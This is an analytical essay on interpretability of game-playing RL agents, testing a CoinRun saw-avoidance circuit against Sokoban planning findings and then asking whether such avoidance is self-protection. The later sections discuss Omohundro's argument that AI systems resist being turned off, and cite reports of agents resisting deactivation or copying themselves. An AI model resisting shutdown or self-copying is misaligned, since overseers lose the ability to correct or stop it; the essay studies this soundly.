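Wang and colleagues propose three tests for a circuit. Let M be the whole network and C the circuit, and let F(C) be the performance that remains after knocking out everything outside C. In GPT-2, F was how much higher the network's output was for the correct name than for the other name, on average. To knock out a component, they replaced its activity with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Setting activity to zero instead gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average level.

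A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole network, so that

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 attention heads had a gap of 0.46, compared with 3.56 for the whole network's performance, so it kept 87% of the performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose that a network contains two identical circuits and that either is enough to produce the behaviour. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. Completeness is meant to catch this. For every subset K of the circuit,

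|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If K is the whole of the circuit that the researcher found, then C without K can do nothing, but M without K still works because of the other circuit.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no irrelevant nodes. For each node v, there should be some set K of other nodes in the circuit such that removing v as well makes a large difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

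The set K matters because nodes that back each other up all look irrelevant when researchers remove them one at a time.

Backups are common in GPT-2. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added these backup heads to the circuit, but it still failed the hardest test of completeness, in which a search for the worst subsets K found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's original performance. A simpler circuit without the backups was more faithful, with a gap of 0.1, but easier to prove incomplete, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse explanation.

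For saws, the natural choice is to replace activity outside the circuit with activity from the same frame without the saw. Then only the circuit carries information about the saw, while the rest of the network handles steps, chasms and enemies as usual. The agent can still play whole levels this way, so researchers can count deaths as well as measure log odds.

### Testing the CoinRun saw feature

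The 2020 CoinRun study labels a direction as a saw detector and shows that it has a causal effect on deaths. The label comes mostly from looking at the frames that activate the direction most. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for a feature, including drawing artificial examples, reading the weights that lead into it, checking which later units use it, and rebuilding it by setting weights by hand. The study reports none of these four tests for the saw direction, and its attempt to synthesize images failed. We therefore don't know which patterns in layers 1a and 2a combine to activate the direction.

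The study also did not trace the path from the detector to the jump. It counted deaths, not jumps, so the edited agent may have jumped too late, not far enough, or not at all. Any account of the path must also explain why the agent ignores saws it has already passed, even though the saw direction should still respond to them. The network has to combine the saw's position with the character's position and speed somewhere between layer 2b and the outputs.

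Nobody has tested whether the saw direction is faithful. The researchers removed the direction and kept everything else. A test of faithfulness would instead let information about saws pass only through that direction.

The direction fails the completeness test. If it is the whole circuit and K is that same direction, removing K leaves the circuit empty. No information about saws then gets through, so the agent should die on them in about 32% of levels, as it did when they were invisible. But when only the direction was removed from the full network, the agent died on saws in only about 13% of levels. The direction easily satisfies minimality, because it is the circuit's only node and it clearly matters.

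*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft on a simulated version of CoinRun, comes closer to testing a path. It identifies directions in the agent's memory for saws, boxes and chasms. Whenever the agent's activity moved in the saw direction, the researchers moved it in the box direction instead. Boxes are safe to land on, so this swap should make the agent treat saws as landing places. The draft reports that the agent jumped onto saws much more often after the swap. Replacing the direction for a chasm containing an island with the direction for a plain chasm reportedly led to more deaths in chasms.

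A swap is a better test than a removal because it predicts a specific mistake. General damage might make the agent die on saws, but would be less likely to make it land on them as if they were boxes. The design is promising, but the draft has placeholders instead of statistics, so it does not yet provide a result.

### What a fuller account looks like

Researchers have traced much more of the path in agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The networks are recurrent, with three layers that each run three times before every move. Each layer has 32 channels laid out like the board, so it is easy to match positions in the network to squares of the puzzle.

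Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such an agent plans ahead. They chose two concepts that a planner might need, each defined for every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each concept takes the value "never" if the agent won't make that move.

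They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from the network's activity. A probe for one square had only 160 parameters and used the activity at that square alone. It did far better than a probe given the same part of the puzzle as input, so the network had already computed much of the answer. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved during the wait, as one would expect if the agent were refining a plan.

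Probes can find information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route, and added a probe's vector wₖ to the activity g at chosen squares:

g′ = g + wₖ

On the short route they added the vector for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. This table gives the success rates, with random vectors of similar size as a control:

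| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely, so a success rate of 56% is less impressive than it would seem without the control. The 200 levels of each type were also rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Still, the trained vectors did much better than the random ones in most cases, and success required the agent to carry out a whole alternative plan instead of just changing one move.

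### From puzzle to plan to move

Bush and colleagues showed that the plan exists and affects the agent's behavior, but they did not show which weights build it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of how the weights build the plan in another network with the same design. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 75, including 59 "path channels", which are active at squares where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction.

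The computation starts with filters that detect the agent, the boxes and the targets, and activate path channels next to them. Other filters extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path reaches a wall, the activity there becomes negative. The same filters carry this negative activity back along the path, which erases the path and lets an alternative grow. Competing paths suppress each other until the stronger one wins. Another group of channels picks the next move from the winning path and passes it to the output.

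The way the network handles walls is the closest thing in this work to hazard avoidance. A wall isn't a hazard, because touching it doesn't end the episode, but the network detects the obstacle and changes its route in response. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative activity at a wall positive in one level, the network stopped erasing the failed path and planned a route straight through the wall. A comparable result for CoinRun would identify the connection through which activity that represents a saw makes running forward less likely.

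They also erased all the path channels' memory of earlier steps, which cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The difference wasn't due to the number of channels, because erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. This isn't quite a test of faithfulness, because the other 37 channels could still compute things from the current image, and some of them, such as those that select the next move, also belong to the proposed mechanism.

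To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited particular channels to try to make the agent take a different move. This worked 99.7% of the time for one group of next-move channels and 86.3% for the box channels, compared with 82.5% for probes for box movement. For the agent's own movement, the channels worked 53.2% of the time and the probes 20.7%. They explain that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe trained to detect saws in CoinRun could likewise rely on platform edges that often occur near saws.

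In the most convincing test, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the network's weights. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and longer paths tended to fade, so they reasoned that strengthening the path-extending filters should help. Multiplying these filters by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 by 40 level. Olah and colleagues had asked for this kind of prediction, and the CoinRun study includes no comparable test for saws. The main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts.

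Even this account is incomplete. The researchers could not label 21 channels, and the labelled features predict the box channels' activity only roughly, with a correlation of 66.4%. Sokoban is also an easy case, because each square of the board has its own place in the network and nothing moves unless the agent moves it.

Bush and colleagues made a first attempt at a game with real hazards, a small version of Pac-Man in which ghosts chase the agent through random mazes. They found little evidence of the concept that had best captured the agent's route in Sokoban. A probe could predict which squares the agent would leave over the next 16 steps, but they call these results very preliminary. They probed for the agent's path but not for the ghosts, so the results don't show how a ghost changes that path.

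### A large agent in an open world

Tracing a circuit is much harder in a larger network such as VPT, the Minecraft agent studied in *Interpretability in Action* (2024). VPT has 250 million parameters and learned from 70,000 hours of human play before further training by reinforcement learning. The researchers examined its 64 attention heads and found recognizable patterns in some, such as one that attends to the current frame when the agent looks up, but they did not trace a circuit.

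Removing the output of a single head changed the agent's actions only when the agent was uncertain, which is a good reason to measure log odds. If an agent jumps with a probability of 99.99%, an edit that lowers the log odds by 2 leaves the probability at 99.93%, a change too small to notice by watching the agent. The same edit lowers a probability of 50% to 12%. A unit can therefore seem irrelevant to avoidance because the researcher tested it only on saws where the agent's decision was already certain.

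*Interpretability in Action* also describes an error that the agent made with its network intact. When the researchers made a villager in brown clothes stand still under tree leaves, the agent punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes, apparently because it mistook him for a tree trunk. Few people would have found this error by studying ordinary play. A proposed saw circuit likewise needs testing in scenes that the game does not normally produce, such as one containing a harmless crate with a jagged grey rim.

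The computation required for testing is another obstacle. One run of VPT took about 15 minutes of processor time, and the researchers needed more than 500 episodes to see one odd behaviour a second time. CoinRun requires much less computation, so it is a better place to try to isolate an avoidance circuit.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass these tests equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined this problem in networks small enough to search thoroughly. It found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour with zero error, and that one circuit could have several valid interpretations. Different algorithms could also match the network's internal activity perfectly.

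For saws, these problems have different solutions. If the agent can jump through either a circuit that uses channel 5 or one that uses channel 9, both circuits are real and a complete explanation includes both. The completeness test should reveal when an explanation leaves one out. But if the disagreement is about whether channel 5 detects saws or jagged grey rims, both descriptions may fit every frame of the normal game, and new artwork would be a way to distinguish them.

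One response is therefore to test candidate circuits against more than one criterion, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also suggests. This works well in a game, where researchers can easily produce new scenes, but it may never narrow the candidates to exactly one circuit. Researchers can next test any scene or edit for which the remaining candidates predict different behaviour. If there is none, the choice between them makes little practical difference.

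A circuit can also depend on the examples that researchers used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing some examples with others that represent the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit. The paper proposes guarantees that a circuit is stable under such changes. Stability would show that a saw circuit doesn't depend on which frames researchers chose, but it could still be wrong if every frame shares a bias, such as saws that always stand on flat ground.

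*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem with the GPT-2 task. A circuit found on sentences with two names had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Circuits found on the three-name sentences scored −0.85 on them, so testing on a different kind of sentence wasn't the only cause of the low scores. These circuits contained 5% of the network's connections, which may have been too few. A saw circuit should be tested separately on saws beside steps, saws after chasms and several saws in a row, because an overall average could hide complete failure on one of these cases.

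### Avoidance with no separable part

A more basic objection is that there may be no saw-avoidance circuit. The agent might spread its response to saws over most of the network and use the same units for everything else. The CoinRun researchers failed to blind their agent to saws completely without harming its other abilities, which is some evidence for this. Olah and colleagues also found a network that detected cars in one unit and then, in the next layer, spread the car feature over several units that mostly detected dogs.

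*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* describes recurrent agents that search for resources while predators threaten them. The agents showed structured, planning-like behaviour that emerged from the network's changing activity, without a separate memory module or world model. Their networks could still have identifiable parts. The Sokoban agents had no built-in planner either, but researchers found particular channels and filters in them that do the planning.

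A mechanism can also be large and still be separable. The path channels, which carry the plan, make up 61% of the channels in the Sokoban network. They still form a useful explanation because they have consistent roles and predictable effects. Similarly, a direction can combine every channel in a layer and still be removable on its own.

The disagreement is partly about how many units the agent's avoidance depends on, which researchers could measure. They could let information about saws through a growing number of units, starting with the most important, and plot how much of the avoidance returns. If 5% of the units restore most of it, there is a compact circuit, but if it returns only when nearly all the units are included, calling any subset "the circuit" would be misleading.

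In that case, it might work better to describe the agent as a finite-state automaton, which moves between a limited number of states as inputs arrive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers described recurrent networks this way in the 1990s. An agent with memory might have states such as "approaching a saw", "in the air" and "landed", even if no small group of units represents any one of them. The 2020 CoinRun agent has no memory, so this approach would suit agents that do have memory better.

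### A protocol for a saw-avoidance circuit

The 2020 agent is a good place to start because its weights are public, it plays cheaply and its makers already have a version of the game with invisible saws. The following procedure adapts Wang and colleagues' methods to it:

1. **Collect pairs of frames.** Save states in which a saw is near the character, and draw each one with and without the saw. Include saws at many distances, saws that the character has already passed, and frames in which the agent is unsure whether to jump. Use half the levels to find the circuit and keep the rest for testing.
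2. **Trace the path backwards.** Begin with the jump outputs. For each unit in the layer before, replace what it sends along that one connection with its activity from the saw-free frame, and measure the drop in the log odds of jumping. Keep the units with the largest effects, then repeat the process for the connections leading into them. Wang and colleagues call this path patching.
3. **Write down predictions.** Use the weights to predict which patterns activate the circuit and how far ahead a saw must be to cause a jump. For example, shifting the circuit's saw activity one cell closer to the character should make the agent jump earlier by the width of one cell.
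4. **Let only the circuit respond to saws.** At every step of play, run the network on the frame with its saws and on the same frame without them. Give all units outside the circuit their saw-free activity. Play 10,000 new levels and count the deaths on saws.
5. **Let everything except the circuit respond to saws.** Now give the circuit's units their saw-free activity and leave the others alone. Do this in one layer at a time, because replacing the whole last hidden layer would blind any agent, whatever the circuit.
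6. **Repeat with enemies.** Use frames with and without an enemy instead of a saw. If the same units also carry most of the information about enemies, this is a general hazard circuit and "saw circuit" is the wrong name.
7. **Repeat with other agents.** Train at least four more from different random starts and search each one separately.

Steps 4 and 5 have to be read together:

| Only the circuit responds to saws | Everything except the circuit responds to saws | Likely explanation |
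|---|---|---|
| Agent avoids saws | Agent dies as if blind to saws | The circuit accounts for the avoidance |
| Agent avoids saws | Agent avoids saws | There is at least one other route |
| Agent dies as if blind to saws | Agent dies as if blind to saws | The circuit is necessary but lacks some parts |
| Agent dies as if blind to saws | Agent avoids saws | The circuit contains the wrong units |

The standard for success should be fixed before the test, because choosing it afterwards would make it too easy to declare success. A reasonable standard, though its limits are arbitrary, is that the circuit must account for 80% of the difference between normal play and play with invisible saws, using no more than a quarter of the units in any layer from 2b onwards. The limit on units is needed because a circuit that included the whole network would meet the 80% requirement automatically.

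Given the death rates in the 2020 study, the proposed circuit fails step 4 if the agent dies on saws in more than about 7% of levels. It fails step 5 if the agent dies on saws in fewer than about 26% of levels when any one layer of the circuit is cut. The original saw direction already fails step 5, at about 13%. If thorough searches of all five agents found no circuit within the size limit that passed both tests, that would be strong evidence against a compact saw-avoidance circuit in this kind of network.

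## When avoidance counts as self-protection

Even a complete map of a saw-avoidance circuit would leave open how to describe what the circuit does. One tempting description is that the agent protects itself. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent has a feature that responds to hazards.
2. That feature makes the agent avoid them.
3. Avoiding hazards keeps the agent in play.
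4. Therefore, the agent has a self-protective mechanism.

The first premise is true of saws in CoinRun, with one qualification. Saws are hazards because of the game's rules, but the saw direction responds to how they look. If someone made saws harmless without redrawing them, the direction would respond as it does now. So the network detects hazards without detecting that they are hazardous.

The second premise is also well supported for saws. The agent died on them about 34 times as often after researchers removed the direction, and no other kind of death increased. The third premise is less certain because "the agent" can mean the character on the screen or the network that controls it.

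### What a saw puts at risk

When the character dies, the game starts a new level and the same network keeps choosing actions. A saw therefore doesn't threaten the network, and jumping over it does nothing to keep the network running, so the third premise is true only of the character.

Taking the coin also ends the level, yet the 2020 agent reaches it in about 199 of every 200 levels. An agent that aimed only to stay in the current level would avoid the coin as carefully as the saws.

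Training handles both endings with the same formula. There is no next state to value when a level ends, so the critic's error at that step is

δ = r − V(s)

Suppose the coin gives a reward of 1 and the critic's estimate was 0.9. Taking the coin produces an error of +0.1, and hitting a saw produces an error of −0.9. The errors differ because only the coin gives a reward, and the calculation has no term for the character's death.

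If CoinRun had a patch of mud that held the character for 100 steps, a discount of 0.999 per step would reduce the coin's value by about 9.5% (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). A coin worth 0.80 from where the character stands would be worth about 0.72 with the mud in the way and nothing if a saw killed the character. The attribution maps in *Understanding RL Vision*, the 2020 CoinRun study, would show both losses as "bad news", and one internal signal could represent both.

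If the character fell into a pit with no exit and nothing dangerous in it, it would stand there unharmed until the game reached the 1,000-step limit that Cobbe and colleagues set, and the agent would get no reward. The agent would lose exactly as much reward by hitting the saw. An agent that only avoids losing reward therefore has no reason to prefer either outcome, but one that preserves its character should choose the pit.

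The argument's conclusion is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the agent has a mechanism for avoiding the loss of reward, and death is one way to lose it, or that the agent has a mechanism for keeping its character alive regardless of the effect on reward. The three premises support the first meaning much better than the second.

### Survival as a means or as an aim

Philosophers call an aim instrumental if it is a means to something else, and final if it is sought for its own sake. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, turns this into two definitions. An agent whose survival is a final aim chooses the policy that maximizes

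E[Σ γᵗ × aliveₜ]

where aliveₜ is 1 if the agent still exists at step t and 0 if not. An agent whose survival is instrumental maximizes the usual discounted reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], and survives because survival helps it collect reward.

If "alive" means that the level is still going, the best way to play CoinRun under the first definition is to find a safe spot and wait. Waiting out all 1,000 steps scores about 632, while taking the coin after 100 steps scores about 95. Trained CoinRun agents don't wait, so survival can't be their only aim. It could still be one of several aims, which the definitions don't cover.

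Altman argues that behaviour alone can't reliably distinguish the two types of agent, because both avoid shutdown in most environments. His proposed detector fits a statistical model to records of an agent's behaviour and measures how strongly two halves of the model's hidden units depend on each other. In grid worlds where he knew each agent's objective, the detector separated the two types perfectly, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the high-entropy control agents.

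The detector scores an agent from its recorded states, actions and rewards, so it must give two agents with identical records the same score, even if they are of different types. To tell the two types apart, researchers need situations in which the agents would behave differently, or evidence from inside the agents' networks.

### The same behaviour with different aims

An agent's behaviour in training can reveal little about its aim. Langosco and colleagues showed this in experiments first reported in 2021 and published at a conference in 2022. They trained agents on levels with a coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, still getting past the obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting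 but uses them for the wrong goal.

The same team ran the 2020 study's published agent in levels with moved coins, and it also went past the coins. That agent's saw direction therefore probably helps it reach the right-hand end of the level, and helps it get the coin only because the coin is usually there.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting this problem, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests that the difference may exist only because the standard agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. If so, avoiding hazards increased the agent's reward even though it wasn't pursuing the coin.

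The problem is easy to reproduce and fairly easy to fix. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another group, repeated the result and found that training with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to reach coins anywhere. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels helped a great deal.

In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent needs nearly the same actions whether it aims to get the coin, reach the right-hand end, or get there alive. Moving the coin separates the first aim from the other two, but it can't separate those two from each other because a dead character never reaches the end. The experiments therefore show that saw avoidance doesn't depend on pursuing the coin, but they don't show whether survival has become an aim in its own right.

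Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests experiment shows how that could happen. Opening a chest earns the agent a reward and uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of them useless, before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the corner of the screen.

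The agent kept pursuing keys after they had stopped being useful, even though they were only ever a means to the reward. An agent could likewise learn to avoid death even when survival doesn't help it get the reward. In every CoinRun training level, an agent that dies doesn't get the coin, so training never corrects an agent that avoids death for its own sake. We can't tell from the reward function alone whether an agent's self-preservation is instrumental.

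### Changing what hazards do

Researchers could separate the possible explanations by changing the consequences of touching a saw. There are three explanations to compare. The agent may avoid saws because they reduce expected reward, or because they kill the character, or because a saw ahead triggers a jump and the consequences play no part. This table shows what each predicts for an agent that has some way of finding out about the change:

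| Change to the game | Avoiding lost reward | Preserving the character | Reacting to the sight of saws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saws do nothing | Ignores saws | Ignores saws | Avoids saws |
| Touching a saw removes the coin, but the level continues | Avoids saws | Ignores saws | Avoids saws |
| Touching a saw kills the character but pays twice as much as the coin | Runs into saws | Avoids saws | Avoids saws |
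| Saws kill only a companion, at no cost to the player | Ignores saws | Ignores saws | Avoids saws |
| Saws kill only a companion, and its death removes the coin | Protects the companion | Ignores saws | Avoids saws in its own path |
| A new object kills the character | Avoids the object | Avoids the object | Ignores the object |

Making saws harmless would show whether the policy merely reacts to them, but it wouldn't distinguish the other two explanations. The best tests for that are one in which the saw removes the coin and one in which dying earns a reward.

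The condition about finding out matters because the 2020 agent has fixed weights and no memory, and a harmless saw looks the same to it as a deadly one. It would presumably keep jumping over saws in the first five tests, whatever had originally shaped the behaviour. Training it further under the new rules creates a different problem, because enough training on reward will make almost any agent follow the reward. Researchers would have to look at its behaviour in the first few levels after the change, before training had replaced the old aim.

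Existing experiments provide only partial evidence. Reaching the coin resembles a rewarded death, since it ends the level with a reward, and agents run straight to it. But the character doesn't die, so someone who thinks the agent preserves its character could reasonably reject the comparison.

The nearest result for the new hazard comes from the version of the game with invisible saws, where the agent often died on saws it had no way to recognize. This is weak evidence, because a new hazard would at least be visible. The edits to the network are more informative, since removing the saw direction or the enemy direction didn't increase deaths from the other hazard. The agent therefore doesn't seem to rely on one general danger detector in that layer, and it might well run into a new kind of hazard until training gave it a detector.

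### How far the agent will go to stay alive

A different design avoids the problem of unfamiliar rules. Researchers could train an agent on levels that contain both ordinary saws and "thief" tiles, which remove the coin but leave the character unharmed. Both cost the whole reward, and the agent would learn about both in training. The researchers would then offer it a short route with a 10% chance of touching the hazard and a long route with no hazard:

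| Route | Steps to the coin | Chance of getting there | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 90% | 0.9 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.814 |
| Long | 400 | 100% | 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.670 |

An agent that maximizes reward takes the short route past either hazard. Suppose the agent also gives the character's survival an extra value of β coins. When the hazard is a saw, the short route is worth 0.814 + 0.9β and the long one 0.670 + β, so the long route is better if β is greater than about 1.44. When the hazard is a thief tile, the character survives on both routes, so β doesn't affect which is better.

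An agent that took the long route around saws but the short route past thief tiles would be acting as if survival were worth at least 1.44 coins in itself. If it avoided the saws only because it overestimated its chance of hitting things, it should take the long route around the tiles too. Researchers would also need to swap the two pictures in half of the trained agents, in case one object is easier to recognize.

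### The chess robot that resists being unplugged

Some researchers would say that requiring survival to be a final aim is too strict. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, or "drives", including self-protection, unless something explicitly counteracts them. In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a chess-playing robot. If someone turns it off, it plays no more games, so by its own standards any action that lets this happen is very bad, and it will try to prevent being turned off. Omohundro calls this an instrumental subgoal in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013).

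The robot needs no survival instinct or fear of death, because almost any goal would lead to the same result. This is why people worried about advanced AI take the argument seriously. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) repeats the argument and adds that people might also deliberately give an AI a self-preservation goal.

The argument applies quite well to death in CoinRun. A dead character collects no coins, so an agent that is good at collecting coins avoids saws. On this view, the saw direction is part of a small case of instrumental self-preservation, even though the agent would give up survival for a larger reward.

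However, Omohundro describes a system that can model the future effects of its actions and choose the ones most likely to achieve its goal. The 2020 CoinRun agent may not do this. It turns one image into action probabilities in a single pass, and the training algorithm could have reinforced jumping over saws simply because it led to more coins. The agent would then behave as Omohundro predicts without considering the future effects of its actions.

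The chess robot's reasoning would also apply outside the game, to any threat it understood, including a person about to unplug it, whereas a learned response to saws applies only to things that look like saws. The CoinRun agent cannot protect itself outside the game, because its nine actions control a character and the images it receives contain no information about the computer it runs on.

This limit doesn't apply to systems that can take a wider range of actions. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments in which recent AI agents resisted deactivation or tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this behavior to agents pursuing goals with tools and awareness of their situation, not to a survival instinct. A CoinRun agent has no such tools or awareness, so we can learn very little about these systems from its saw direction.

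### Survival circuits without fear

Neuroscience offers a less demanding notion of self-protection. LeDoux (2012), in *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, describes survival circuits, which detect particular challenges or opportunities and control the responses to them. Defence against harm is one of their functions, along with feeding, drinking, temperature control and reproduction. These circuits influence feelings only indirectly, and producing feelings isn't their function. LeDoux traces their origins to very simple mechanisms, such as bacteria's ability to retreat from harmful chemicals.

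If a bacterium's retreat is a primitive form of defence, it seems fair to say the same of a network that makes a character jump over saws, even if training favoured the jump because it led to coins and not because it kept the character alive. Evolution also favours survival because it helps organisms reproduce, and we still regard an animal's defences as being for survival. In a related comparison, Langosco and colleagues note that evolution selects for genetic fitness, but people care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

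LeDoux also lists what happens when a survival circuit becomes active. The 2020 CoinRun agent matches only a small part of the list:

| Effect of an active survival circuit | Counterpart in the CoinRun agent |
|---|---|
| Certain responses gain priority | Probably: a saw ahead should make jumping more likely |
| Other activities give way | Yes, but trivially, because the action probabilities add up to 1 |
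| Brain and body become aroused | None |
| Attention turns to the threat | None: the same filters process every image |
| Motivational systems engage | None known |
| Learning occurs | Only during training, through a separate algorithm |
| Memories form | None |

Calling this a "circuit" also overstates what researchers have established, since nobody has traced how the saw direction leads to a jump. A response has to come early enough to prevent harm, and a feature reported in a Ms. Pac-Man agent activates only once the last life is being lost, which is too late to protect the character.

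In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) is mainly concerned with language. He recommends the term "defensive survival circuit" over "fear circuit" because words for mental states lead people to attribute feelings to a mechanism that may not have any. Some earlier psychologists used "fear" to mean only the link between a threat and a response, but most readers assumed they meant the feeling.

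He also argues that fear often accompanies flight without causing it. On his account, information about a threat travels along separate routes, one controlling behaviour and another contributing to conscious experience. The CoinRun network is loosely similar, though nothing suggests that it feels anything. The same response to a saw can lower the critic's estimate and raise the actor's probability of jumping, but the critic's output doesn't cause the jump, so it is wrong to interpret "bad news" as alarm that makes the agent jump.

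Scarantino, in *Are LeDoux’s survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, doesn't accept LeDoux's vocabulary and prefers to reserve words such as "fear" for motive states, which may or may not involve feelings. The word could then in principle apply to a machine without implying that the machine is conscious. The machine would still need a motive state, and it isn't clear that the CoinRun agent has one.

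### What a policy without memory lacks

*Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* summarizes four signs that Anderson and Adolphs, who study emotion in animals, proposed for recognizing such a state: it is positive or negative, it varies in intensity, it outlasts whatever triggered it, and different situations can produce it. *Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state* claims much the same properties for a state that certain brain cells produce in animals facing a threat.

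The CoinRun agent's saw response arguably has the first two properties, since its effect on the critic is usually negative and its strength varies. But the agent has no memory, so the response can't continue once the saw is out of sight, which is why a saw hidden behind an enemy could kill the character. An animal that has just seen a predator go behind a bush can stay on guard. There is also little sign that different hazards produce a shared state, since saws and left-moving enemies have separate directions. A shared state might exist in a later layer, but the study found the later layers hard to interpret.

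"Self-protective" is therefore probably too strong a word for this agent if it implies a state of being under threat. It is more accurate to say that training on coins taught the agent to avoid saws. The stronger description might fit an agent with memory. To test one, researchers could show it a saw, hide the saw behind a harmless crate, and check whether the agent stays cautious. They could also check whether an enemy produces the same internal state.

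A policy without memory may still have goals. Langosco and colleagues used a test for goals that doesn't depend on whether the policy has memory. It compares whether an agent's path through a small grid world is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed rule with no goal. The test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a policy was goal-directed if it could reach a goal placed anywhere, and the same for one that reliably went to the wrong place. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and got lost elsewhere.

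However, the test can only cover goals that researchers put on its list, and in the grid world every goal was a square to reach. Adding "stay alive" to the list for CoinRun wouldn't help much in ordinary levels, where avoiding saws fits that goal and reaching the end equally well. The levels with saws and thief tiles would suit the test better, because the two goals lead to different routes there. The researchers also point out that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.
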